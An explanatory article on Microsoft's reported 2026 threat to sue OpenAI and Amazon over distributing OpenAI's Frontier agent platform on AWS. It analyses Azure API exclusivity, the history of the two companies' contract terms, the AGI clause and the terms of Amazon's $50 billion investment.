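# Microsoft's Threat to Sue over OpenAI's Cloud Deal with Amazon

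## The report of March 2026 and the companies involved

The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over a plan to sell Frontier through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Frontier was OpenAI's new platform for running AI agents. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and their contract required the programming interfaces to OpenAI's models to run only on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft thought the plan would break that contract, but OpenAI disagreed. The two companies removed the restriction from the contract on 27 April 2026, and no court ruled on whether the plan would have broken the earlier terms.

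### The story and its sources

The *Financial Times* published its story on Wednesday 18 March. Less than three weeks earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS had become the only outside cloud company with the right to distribute Frontier. These were separate commitments, as BTW Media later pointed out, but headlines combined them into a "$50 billion cloud deal". Microsoft's complaint was about the distribution of Frontier.

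The newspaper's sources said Amazon and OpenAI were building a technical system to work around the Azure clause. Microsoft executives doubted that such a system was feasible and thought it "would violate the spirit, if not the letter, of their agreement", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft reportedly threatens to sue OpenAI and Amazon* (2026). The phrase leaves unclear whether they thought the system would breach the contract's actual terms, which matters if Microsoft sues. Turner, in *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights*, understood Microsoft to be complaining of bad faith and perhaps conceding that the terms would not be broken. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* described a breach of "either the spirit or the letter".

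The most widely repeated remarks came from someone the newspaper described only as a person familiar with Microsoft's position. "We know our contract," this person said. "We will sue them if they breach it." The person added that if Amazon and OpenAI wanted to bet on the creativity of their lawyers, Microsoft was the side to back. The threat was conditional on a breach, and it concerned a product that AWS had not yet begun to sell.

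PYMNTS's *Microsoft Considers Suing to Halt Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* relayed an account from a person familiar with OpenAI's position, who said that the company considered its plans with Amazon compatible with its Microsoft contract. The same person doubted that Microsoft would invite the scrutiny of a lawsuit while regulators were investigating its cloud business. According to Turner, OpenAI held that it could make new products with third parties as long as it did not offer them primarily as an API, and that the Amazon deal gave no back door to the models themselves. A third unnamed person, whom Windows Report described as close to the matter, said that "the last thing OpenAI needs is another court case right now".

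Amazon also seems to have taken the Azure clause seriously. *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Carey, 2026) reports that AWS had told its employees how to describe the new system. They could say that it was "powered by" or "integrates with" OpenAI, but not suggest that customers could reach the models through AWS's own APIs. Tom's Hardware listed "enables access" and "calls on" among the phrases to avoid. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had used the safer wording in the company's February announcement, which quoted him on customers "eager to run services powered by OpenAI models on AWS". The guidance is poor evidence that the system broke the clause, since a careful company would issue the same guidance either way.

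None of the outlets that relayed the story attributed any of it to a named person at the three companies. The sources also had their own reasons to speak, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon were in talks to settle the matter without litigation before Frontier's launch, and a threat made through a newspaper is a bargaining tactic in such talks. The quotation is therefore better evidence of what Microsoft's camp wanted OpenAI to hear than of any decision to sue. Carey wrote on the same day that a lawsuit was not thought imminent. In Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group, an outside analyst who spoke under his own name, said the companies would probably negotiate a resolution.

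"Launch" here means Frontier's wider release. OpenAI had already introduced Frontier on 5 February, but only to a limited set of customers, and had promised broader availability over the following months. In the March talks, the companies were trying to resolve the dispute before that wider release.

### What Microsoft said on the record

Reuters picked up the story within hours. Tanna wrote in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* that the agency "could not immediately verify the report" and that none of the three companies had replied to its questions. Reuters' updated version (2026), under the same title, included an emailed statement from a Microsoft spokesperson, but Amazon and OpenAI had still not answered.

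In the statement, the spokesperson quoted a sentence that Microsoft and OpenAI had published together on 27 February: "Azure remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs." (A stateless API keeps nothing between one request and the next.) The spokesperson then expressed confidence that OpenAI respected "the importance of living up to this legal obligation".

The word "this" ties the obligation to the sentence before it, so Microsoft was publicly asserting one fairly narrow right. The *Financial Times* printed only the second part, with "[its] legal obligation" in place of "this legal obligation", so it reads like a general warning to keep promises. Microsoft did not say in either version that OpenAI had breached anything or that it would sue OpenAI; only the unnamed person talked of suing.

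That second sentence has also led to some confusion about who broke the story. Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026) credited it to the *Financial Times*, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights* credited it to The Information, a subscription technology news site. The Information's own article, *Microsoft Grows Concerned That OpenAI-AWS Product May Violate Azure Contract* (Holmes, 2026), ran the sentence on 19 March and acknowledged that the *Financial Times* had reported Microsoft's comments earlier. *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* (Jackson, 2026) credits the *Financial Times* with the first report of the dispute as a whole.

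Holmes may have had part of the story sooner. He attributed the executives' worry to a person who had "previously" described it, which suggests an earlier conversation and possibly an earlier article, though he gave no date. His account centred on the Stateful Runtime Environment, a system for running agents that OpenAI and Amazon planned to build together on AWS, whereas the *Financial Times* focused on Frontier. The February announcement listed the two products separately, and the contract might well treat them differently.

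The March report's anonymously sourced claim that Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about the contract is well supported. In late April, The Information reported, citing people who had spoken to leaders at both companies, that OpenAI thought its contract allowed the Amazon arrangement and Microsoft did not. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had held a series of meetings about it. How close Microsoft came to filing a complaint is much less certain.

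Microsoft does not appear to have filed a lawsuit. Foley (2026) wrote in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, on the day the companies announced their new terms, that Microsoft had "made some noises" about the AWS deal but "didn't take legal action". BTW Media found no public filing or ruling, and no such suit had come to light by early December 2026. ChatGPT users have sued Microsoft in federal court in California over a similar issue, alleging that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge threw out their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

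### Clouds, APIs and agents

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the computers in them. Customers such as banks and retailers pay for the computing they use instead of buying machines, and they usually also pay for software that the provider runs for them, including databases, security tools and, increasingly, AI models. AWS and Azure are two of the largest cloud providers and compete for the same corporate customers. AI developers are also very large cloud customers, because training and running a large model takes more computers than most of them own.

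An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software use another. For example, an insurer that wants a model to summarise claim letters can have its program send each letter to the model's API and file the summary that comes back, without anyone opening a chat window. The insurer pays by the amount of text sent and received. This is the basic way for a business to buy access to a model it wants to build into its own products, so control over the API is valuable enough to fight over.

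The company that hosts the API runs the model on its computers and earns money from the traffic. Amazon does this through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives AWS customers access to models from several developers, but Bedrock did not have OpenAI's leading models. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that customers who wanted those models went to Microsoft for the first three years of the AI boom. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said that customers had been asking for them "for a really long time".

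Frontier offers more than an API. It is a platform on which an organisation builds and manages AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses other software. OpenAI (2026) introduced it by comparing the agents to new employees who need onboarding, and the design follows the comparison quite closely. Frontier connects a company's scattered systems (data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools) so that every agent draws on the same information. Agents can open files, run code and store memories of past jobs. The platform has tools for checking how well they perform, and it gives each agent its own identity with explicit permissions. The agents may come from OpenAI, the customer's own staff or another vendor. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first adopters.

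One of OpenAI's examples concerns a manufacturer whose engineers spent about four hours tracing the cause of each failed hardware test. Agents now collect the simulation logs, internal documents and code, investigate, and identify the most likely cause in a few minutes. These figures come from OpenAI's own sales announcement, but the example shows the contractual difficulty. An agent must repeatedly call a model to decide which log to open, what the error means and where to look next. The manufacturer buys a finished platform and may never write code that calls a model, but the platform still depends on sending requests to one, which has to run on someone's computers.

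### Partners who are also rivals

Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and added $10 billion in early 2023, and Foley gives the total as $13 billion. It was also OpenAI's cloud provider, at first the only one. Microsoft's exclusivity was later reduced to a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. An agreement in October 2025 ended that right but kept Microsoft's exclusivity over the APIs. In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services (InfoQ, 2026).

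Microsoft also built OpenAI's models into its own products and resold them to Azure customers, while OpenAI sold the same models directly. Holmes and McLaughlin described this awkward arrangement in *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers*, within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2026 The Information reported that over three years businesses had bought more access to the models from OpenAI than from Microsoft. Microsoft still received some benefit from OpenAI's sales, because OpenAI owed it 20% of its revenue.

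Frontier intensified the rivalry because Microsoft also wants to be the company that supplies large organisations with AI agents. Selling Frontier through AWS would put OpenAI's product in front of the customers of Microsoft's main cloud competitor.

Amazon became involved with OpenAI later than Microsoft did, but it now has nearly as many roles. It invests in OpenAI and supplies it with computing. OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years and agreed to use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon also distributes Frontier and is set to become a customer, since OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies would develop customised models for Amazon's consumer-facing applications. Amazon also competes with OpenAI through its own family of models, Nova.

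OpenAI dealt with both Microsoft and Amazon partly out of need. Turner attributed its push to loosen its early contracts to the enormous cost of building and running its models, which one supplier's terms could no longer comfortably accommodate. Microsoft and Amazon did not rely on OpenAI alone either. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, trains its models on Amazon's chips, and Microsoft had also begun working with Anthropic.

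### Main events, 2019 to mid-2026

- 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI and becomes its exclusive cloud provider.
- Early 2023: Microsoft invests a further $10 billion.
- Summer 2025: OpenAI agrees to run some of its services on Google's cloud.
- September 2025: Microsoft and OpenAI sign a non-binding deal on new terms for their partnership.
- 28 October 2025: Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal but keeps its API exclusivity.
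- 5 February 2026: OpenAI introduces Frontier to a limited set of customers.
- 27 February 2026: Amazon and OpenAI announce their partnership; Microsoft and OpenAI publish a joint statement on theirs.
- 18 March 2026: The *Financial Times* reports that Microsoft is considering legal action.
- 27 April 2026: Microsoft and OpenAI drop the exclusivity, as told in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).
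- 28 April 2026: AWS opens a preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).
- 11 May 2026: The Information reports that the new terms will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030.

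## What Microsoft's exclusive rights covered

Between 2019 and 2026 Microsoft held four kinds of special rights over OpenAI's business. Press coverage often called all of them "exclusivity", but they prevented different things and ended at different times. By March 2026 Microsoft had given up the two covering the supply of computing and still held the two covering the API and the technology behind the models.

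### Four different rights

| Right | When Microsoft held it | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Sole supply of computing | Agreed in July 2019; ended in January 2025 | OpenAI renting computers from another cloud company without Microsoft's consent |
| Right of first refusal | January to October 2025 | OpenAI buying new capacity elsewhere before Microsoft had turned down the chance to supply it |
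| API exclusivity | Part of sole supply until January 2025; a separate right from then until April 2026 | Another cloud company hosting OpenAI's API |
| Exclusive licence to intellectual property | From September 2020 for GPT-3, later for all models and products; non-exclusive since April 2026 | OpenAI licensing the same technology to another company |

If OpenAI wanted to train a model on Amazon's computers, a sole-supply clause would forbid it, while a right of first refusal would allow it once Microsoft had declined the work. API exclusivity would not apply, because customers do not send requests to a model in training. The exclusive licence would not apply either, because Amazon would only be renting out machines and would gain no right to use the model.

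API exclusivity, however, bars OpenAI from having AWS run the API, even when Microsoft has no computers to spare. An insurer's claim letters, for example, could not go through the API to a model in an Amazon data centre. OpenAI also could not give Amazon a copy of the model to build into whatever Amazon likes, because that would require a licence that OpenAI has promised to Microsoft alone.

API exclusivity restricted only where the API ran. Microsoft (2025) confirmed in January that customers could still buy access from Microsoft or OpenAI, and their requests went to Azure either way. A retailer with all its software on AWS could use the API by sending requests over the internet to Microsoft's data centres, but it could not buy the API from Amazon as an AWS service.

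### One cloud for everything, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI could once choose among computing providers. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describes an August 2016 email exchange about switching away from Amazon. Altman complained that Amazon had become difficult about terms and conditions, and Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, slightly preferred Microsoft.

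In July 2019 OpenAI gave up that freedom as part of the deal that brought Microsoft's first $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would "become our exclusive cloud provider". The announcement probably used the future tense because OpenAI still had to move its services to Azure, which Microsoft (2019) listed among the terms. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), the arrangement would benefit OpenAI by securing the infrastructure that large AI projects need.

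Microsoft's commercial rights were weaker at this stage. Microsoft became OpenAI's "preferred partner" for bringing new technology to market, a term that did not rule out other partners. OpenAI did not yet have a commercial product. It said that building one was the obvious way to pay for computing but would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead.

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, and that September it licensed GPT-3, the most powerful language model behind the API, to Microsoft. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model, but said in the same post that OpenAI would continue to offer GPT-3 through its own API, which ran on Azure. OpenAI (2020) left the word "exclusive" out of its headline and assured developers that their access would not change. The opening paragraph of InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3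 AI Model* (2020) noted the apparent contradiction.

A Microsoft spokesperson explained to The Verge that the licence gave Microsoft unique access to the model's underlying code. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," Altman wrote in a private text message to Musk that October, which later became a trial exhibit. He also said OpenAI kept the freedom to release its work itself. Altman had a reason to make the licence sound modest, because Musk had just complained in public that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, but his account was much the same as Microsoft's.

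Lawyers often reserve "exclusive licence" for a licence that bars even the owner from using the property, and use "sole licence" for one that lets the owner keep using it. Microsoft's right looks closer to a sole licence, because it kept other companies from getting the model itself but left OpenAI free to sell access to it.

Nadella explained in court in May 2026 why Microsoft wanted the technology as well as the cloud business. By his account, which GeekWire reported, Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and diverting scarce computers from its own AI teams. He had written in an internal email in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM built its personal computers around an operating system that Microsoft supplied and remained free to sell to IBM's rivals.)

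Microsoft and OpenAI announced the third phase of their partnership in January 2023, after a second investment in 2021. Microsoft (2023) said that Azure, as sole supplier, would run all of OpenAI's work "across research, products and API services". Microsoft loosened its exclusive hold on research computing in January 2025 and on products other than APIs that October, but kept exclusive rights to the API until April 2026.

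### The right of first refusal, January to October 2025

By the start of 2025 OpenAI wanted more computing power than it could comfortably get from one supplier. On 21 January it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others. Microsoft published new terms the same day, and GeekWire reported that they cleared the way for the project.

Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI’s Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity* explained that OpenAI could use another cloud provider if Microsoft refused to sell it more Azure capacity. Microsoft did not say in its announcement how long it had to decide, or whether it had to match a rival's price. Those details matter in practice because a supplier with months to decide can delay a purchase without refusing it.

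Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's plan to build additional computing capacity, mainly for research and training. The word "approved" suggests that until then OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission to build capacity even for its own research.

The January terms also made API exclusivity a separate right. While Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's computing, it hosted the API automatically. Once other companies could supply computing, Microsoft needed a specific promise to keep OpenAI from moving the API to them. Microsoft announced that the OpenAI API "is exclusive to Azure, runs on Azure" and said this exclusivity would last for the duration of the contract, through 2030.

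By the autumn, OpenAI had used its new freedom to take on Google as a cloud supplier and, reportedly, to agree to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. Presumably Microsoft had either declined to supply that capacity or approved the purchases in advance.

### The October agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The contract is not public, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's (2025) list of eleven changes and its short statement of what stayed the same.

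Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and also named Microsoft as a defendant. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, including emails, slide decks and deposition transcripts, which reveal a lot about how Microsoft's executives negotiated. The trial exhibits also include the 36-page agreement of 2019, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. It predates the API by a year, so it is unlikely to settle what the companies meant by an "API product" in October 2025.

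Microsoft kept its "Azure API exclusivity", and OpenAI gained the right to develop some products jointly with third parties. Two rules came with that right:

- If OpenAI developed an API product with another company, only Azure could host it.
- "Non-API products may be served on any cloud provider."

Under the first rule, Amazon could not run an API product on its own cloud even if it had built the product with OpenAI. Without this restriction, OpenAI might have added a partner's name to its API and moved it to another cloud.

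The second rule is harder to interpret. It directly follows two sentences about joint products, so it may apply only to those. But its wording has no such limit, and Gartner's *The Next Chapter of Microsoft—OpenAI* (2025) interpreted it as allowing non-API products in general to run on several clouds. The difference could matter for Frontier, which OpenAI introduced as its own product. If the rule covers only joint products, OpenAI would have no express permission to run Frontier on AWS. It might not need permission, however, because Microsoft was no longer its sole supplier and the exclusivity Microsoft had kept covered APIs.

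OpenAI did not define "API product" in the published list. A direct software connection to a model clearly is one, and ChatGPT in a browser presumably is not. Many business products fall in between because employees use them on screen and other software can also send them instructions. The full contract may well contain a definition, but without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the test depends on how customers use a product or on how it works internally.

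The agreement also ended Microsoft's right of first refusal. OpenAI announced this in the same sentence as its promise to buy "an incremental $250B of Azure services", on top of its existing commitments. This suggests that Microsoft gave up its chance to bid first on everything in exchange for a guaranteed order.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products was extended through 2032, but it no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. Its rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end by 2030 at the latest. The companies' definition of research excluded model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture and the code that runs a finished model. Microsoft could therefore still run OpenAI's released models after its research rights ended.

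*Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, contrasts this licence with Amazon's position. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but has no comparable rights over its technology. It offers Anthropic's Claude models to customers on Bedrock, but BCLP regards that as a distribution channel. A cloud company can evidently sell a developer's models without the kind of licence that OpenAI gave Microsoft.

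### The link to artificial general intelligence

Both of Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights were to last "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", an unusual end point for a commercial contract. AGI usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The companies' 2019 contract defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". They took the phrase almost word for word from OpenAI's 2018 charter, where OpenAI used it to state its purpose.

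A phrase of that kind is hard to apply because someone has to decide which work counts and how much of it a system must do better than people. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the companies' attempts to define AGI. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, a 2023 agreement provided that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

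In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to declare AGI early, because the declaration could free it to sell its API through every cloud. With the panel in place, OpenAI could not end Microsoft's exclusivity over the API just by declaring AGI.

The October terms extended Microsoft's licence through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, so it seems that AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity but not its access. In January Microsoft had described its API exclusivity as lasting through 2030, but the published October terms tied its end to the arrival of AGI and gave no calendar date. If the panel never verified AGI, nothing in those terms would have ended the exclusivity.

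None of this had come into play when the dispute over AWS began. In their joint statement of 27 February, the companies still described Microsoft's licence as exclusive and confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed (Microsoft, 2026). They ended both exclusive rights by agreement two months later, though Microsoft kept a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026).

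### Three cases at the boundary

OpenAI already had dealings with AWS when Microsoft objected to the sale of Frontier. They help to show where Microsoft's rights stopped.

#### The $38 billion purchase of computing

Less than a week after the October agreement, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from AWS over seven years. RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS* reported that Amazon would provide hundreds of thousands of chips, including Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. OpenAI would start using AWS immediately, and all the planned capacity was due by the end of 2026. The companies said the chips would help power ChatGPT's responses and train new models.

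Microsoft could have forbidden this purchase before January 2025. Between January and October, OpenAI would have had to offer Microsoft the work first. By November neither restriction applied. The stated uses did not infringe the API exclusivity either, because training does not involve customers and ChatGPT is a product people use directly. Amazon was only the supplier and gained no right to sell OpenAI's models. OpenAI could not have used the same chips to answer API requests from ordinary commercial customers.

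Some coverage in March 2026 did not reflect this change. Thurrott's *Microsoft Could Sue OpenAI for Contract Breach* cited the *Financial Times* for the claim that the contract "requires OpenAI to give Microsoft the right of first refusal". OpenAI's published terms show that Microsoft had given up that right almost five months earlier, and both RTÉ and Gartner reported this in November. Thurrott's article also described Microsoft's API right as covering "stateful" use, but the February joint statement uses the word "stateless".

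The error about the right of first refusal makes Microsoft's position look much stronger than it was. If Microsoft had still held that right, it could have objected to almost any new computing that OpenAI bought from Amazon, whatever OpenAI used it for. Without it, Microsoft had to show that the companies were putting an API, or something that counted as one, on a cloud other than Azure.

#### Open-weight models on Bedrock

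Amazon was already offering some OpenAI models on Bedrock by November 2025. These were open-weight models, so anyone could download the weights OpenAI had published and run them. Amazon ran copies on its own computers and sold access to the models.

An AWS customer could therefore use an OpenAI model through an Amazon API. This did not infringe Microsoft's exclusivity, because the API belonged to Amazon and OpenAI played no part in running the service. Microsoft's right therefore cannot have barred other clouds from offering API access to every OpenAI model. The exclusivity makes more sense as a rule about models that OpenAI does not release and that customers can use only through a service.

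Publishing a model's weights could conflict with the exclusive licence. Microsoft had obtained a copy of GPT-3 that no other company could have, and publishing weights makes a copy available to everyone. That is probably why OpenAI needed a contract term on open-weight models. The October agreement allowed it to release those that "meet requisite capability criteria", but the criteria were not public. The criteria may well have set an upper limit on capability, since Microsoft would not have wanted OpenAI to give away the models that Azure customers were paying for.

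OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August, two months before the October term, so that term cannot fully explain the models on Bedrock. Either the earlier contract already allowed the release or Microsoft agreed to it separately.

#### Sales to the US government

AWS sales of OpenAI technology to US government bodies relied on a different exception, based on who the customer was. Since October 2025, OpenAI had been free to "provide API access to US government national security customers" on any cloud, so AWS could host the same API for the Pentagon that it could not host for a bank.

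The companies did not publish a reason for the exception, but it was probably practical. Defence and intelligence agencies keep classified data in specially secured clouds, some of which AWS runs. They cannot simply send that data to Azure each time they use a model, so the model has to run where the data is stored.

The exception for "national security customers" plainly covers the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but not the whole federal government. The Department of Agriculture, for example, would not normally qualify. Before April 2026, AWS could have supplied such an agency with an OpenAI product only if it was an open-weight model or something other than an API, the same limit that applied to private companies.

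## What was signed and said on 27 February 2026

On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon and, separately, published a joint statement with Microsoft about their existing partnership. Amazon also submitted part of its new contract to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of what outsiders know about the disputed terms comes from these documents. The companies did not publish the contract under which AWS would offer OpenAI's services.

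### The five parts of the Amazon deal

The "$50 billion deal" that Reuters reported in March was Amazon's purchase of shares in OpenAI. None of Microsoft's published rights prevented OpenAI from selling shares to a competitor. In its announcement, OpenAI had listed the investment separately from the other four parts of the package.

| Part | What the companies announced | Who pays or supplies whom |
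|---|---|---|
| Investment | Amazon buys $50 billion of OpenAI shares | Amazon pays OpenAI |
| Computing | OpenAI buys another $100 billion of AWS services over eight years, on top of the earlier $38 billion | OpenAI pays Amazon |
| Stateful Runtime Environment (SRE) | The companies develop it together and offer it on Bedrock | Both supply AWS customers |
| Frontier | AWS becomes the only outside cloud company to distribute it | OpenAI supplies customers through AWS |
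| Custom models | The companies adapt OpenAI models for Amazon's own applications | OpenAI supplies Amazon |

OpenAI's new order for computing from AWS is twice as large as Amazon's investment in OpenAI. The order averages $12.5 billion a year, although the companies published no schedule. If OpenAI spends Amazon's investment on AWS, Amazon gets the money back as revenue. InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* (2026) noted that readers of the technology forum Hacker News were worried about such circular financing.

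As part of the order, OpenAI promised to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. AI companies describe the size of a data centre by its electrical power, and GeekWire compared one gigawatt to the output of a large nuclear power plant. The commitment covers Amazon's Trainium3 chips and their successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expected to start delivering in 2027. According to the announcement, this capacity would support demand for the SRE, "Frontier, and other advanced workloads". OpenAI therefore expected at least some of Frontier's work to run on Amazon's chips.

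The SRE stores what an agent needs to remember between the steps of a task. In *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), OpenAI promised a system that "runs natively in Amazon Bedrock" and operates inside each customer's own AWS environment. A bank with its records and security rules on AWS, for example, could have its agents work there too. The companies expected to launch the SRE within a few months, and until then interested businesses could only fill in a form. AWS released it as Bedrock Managed Agents after Microsoft had given up its exclusivity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*.

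On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) warned that Amazon and OpenAI would "have to tread carefully" to avoid breaking OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

The custom models attracted less attention. The companies announced that Amazon's own developers would be able to adapt OpenAI's models for Amazon's "customer-facing applications", alongside its Nova models. Axios reported that Amazon could offer custom versions "directly", which might suggest that AWS would sell them to its customers, but the announcement was narrower than that. Axios also thought that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, might benefit, but the companies did not name it or say where the custom models would run.

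AWS customers may also have been due to receive customised versions of OpenAI's open-weight models, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. These would have been easier to reconcile with Microsoft's rights, since AWS already ran open-weight models on Bedrock without OpenAI's involvement.

### How Amazon would pay the $50 billion

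Amazon's purchase was part of a $110 billion funding round in which Nvidia and SoftBank each contributed $30 billion. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Microsoft had not joined when the round was announced, although GeekWire cited a CNBC report that it still had the option to.

Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing used to tell investors about an important event, summarises the terms of the investment. Amazon attached the contract for the larger part of the investment, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), with some passages blacked out. Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion on 31 March, subject to closing conditions. Even this first payment was not yet due when the *Financial Times* published its story on 18 March.

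Amazon committed to invest the remaining $35 billion over a longer period. It agreed to buy about 21.8 million shares in the first payment and 50.9 million later, which works out at roughly $687.69 a share in both cases. It could buy some or all of the later shares at any time before OpenAI went public, so it could wait to see how OpenAI performed and still buy at February's price.

It could not necessarily wait and then decline, because either of two events would oblige it to buy all the remaining shares:

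- OpenAI reaches a specified milestone. OpenAI must tell Amazon within two business days, and Amazon must pay five business days after receiving the notice. Amazon blacked out the definition of the milestone.
- OpenAI prepares to list its shares in the United States. OpenAI must notify Amazon after filing confidentially with the SEC, and at least six weeks before the expected listing. Amazon must pay four weeks after that notice or five business days after OpenAI files publicly, whichever is later.

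In the summary, Amazon described the second event as OpenAI completing a public listing, but the contract sets an earlier deadline, which would normally fall before the shares start trading. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). The filing allowed OpenAI to notify Amazon but did not by itself make the money due. Amazon had completed the whole investment by the end of July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

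Journalists speculated that the secret milestone was the achievement of AGI, which already had a role in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. GeekWire thought Altman had ruled this out by telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark does not fully rule it out, because he was talking about deals that end with AGI, whereas the milestone would trigger a payment. The published text does not indicate what the milestone was.

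Even after one of these events, Amazon did not have to pay until the contract's other conditions were met. For example, any necessary regulators had to approve the purchase, and OpenAI could not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself. Amazon blacked out several more conditions, including two under the heading "Commercial Agreements" and one about an undefined "Specified Event", so outsiders cannot tell whether a lawsuit by Microsoft would have let Amazon delay the payment.

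Amazon told the press that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". But the contract allowed the commitment to remain open until 31 December 2028, when Amazon's obligation to invest any remaining amount would end.

### The clause that tied the investment to the AWS services

The investment was legally separate from the commercial agreements. An Amazon investment subsidiary agreed to buy the shares from OpenAI Group PBC, the parent of OpenAI's business. Other subsidiaries of the two companies signed a cloud services agreement and a joint collaboration agreement on the same day. Amazon's filing described the joint collaboration agreement in one sentence, as a contract to make "certain services using OpenAI models" available to Amazon and on AWS. The agreement probably covers the SRE, the distribution of Frontier and the custom models, since each fits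 that description.

Amazon's obligation to buy the remaining shares would end automatically on "the valid termination of the JCA [joint collaboration agreement] in accordance with its terms". OpenAI would keep any money it had already received but lose its right to the rest. Amazon would lose its right to buy more shares at the February price.

This clause connected the $50 billion to Microsoft's complaint, though less directly than the headlines suggested. If Microsoft had forced Amazon and OpenAI to abandon the joint collaboration agreement, OpenAI could have lost up to $35 billion of investment. But the clause would have been activated only if one of the companies terminated the agreement on valid grounds, or if both ended it in a way it allowed. A delay to one product, or even a breach of the agreement, would not have been enough. As GeekWire pointed out, nobody outside the companies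 knows what the valid grounds were, because the agreement is not public.

Under the contract for the shares, either Amazon or OpenAI could ask a Delaware court to order the other to complete the sale. The contract limited damages to the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. These provisions did not limit claims under the joint collaboration agreement, so Amazon might have had a separate claim if OpenAI failed to deliver the promised services.

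### What Microsoft and OpenAI told the public

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft each published the joint statement on their own website. The two versions are identical apart from trivial differences, so neither company could later dismiss the wording as the other's interpretation.

Microsoft and OpenAI said they were making a statement because OpenAI had announced new funding and new partners that day, and they wanted people to understand the news "within the existing construct of our partnership". They wrote that "nothing about today's announcements in any way changes the terms" they had published in October.

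The companies were therefore presenting the statement as a description of their contract, not announcing an amendment. Where the February wording differs from October's, either the full contract already contained the distinction or at least one of the public summaries was inaccurate.

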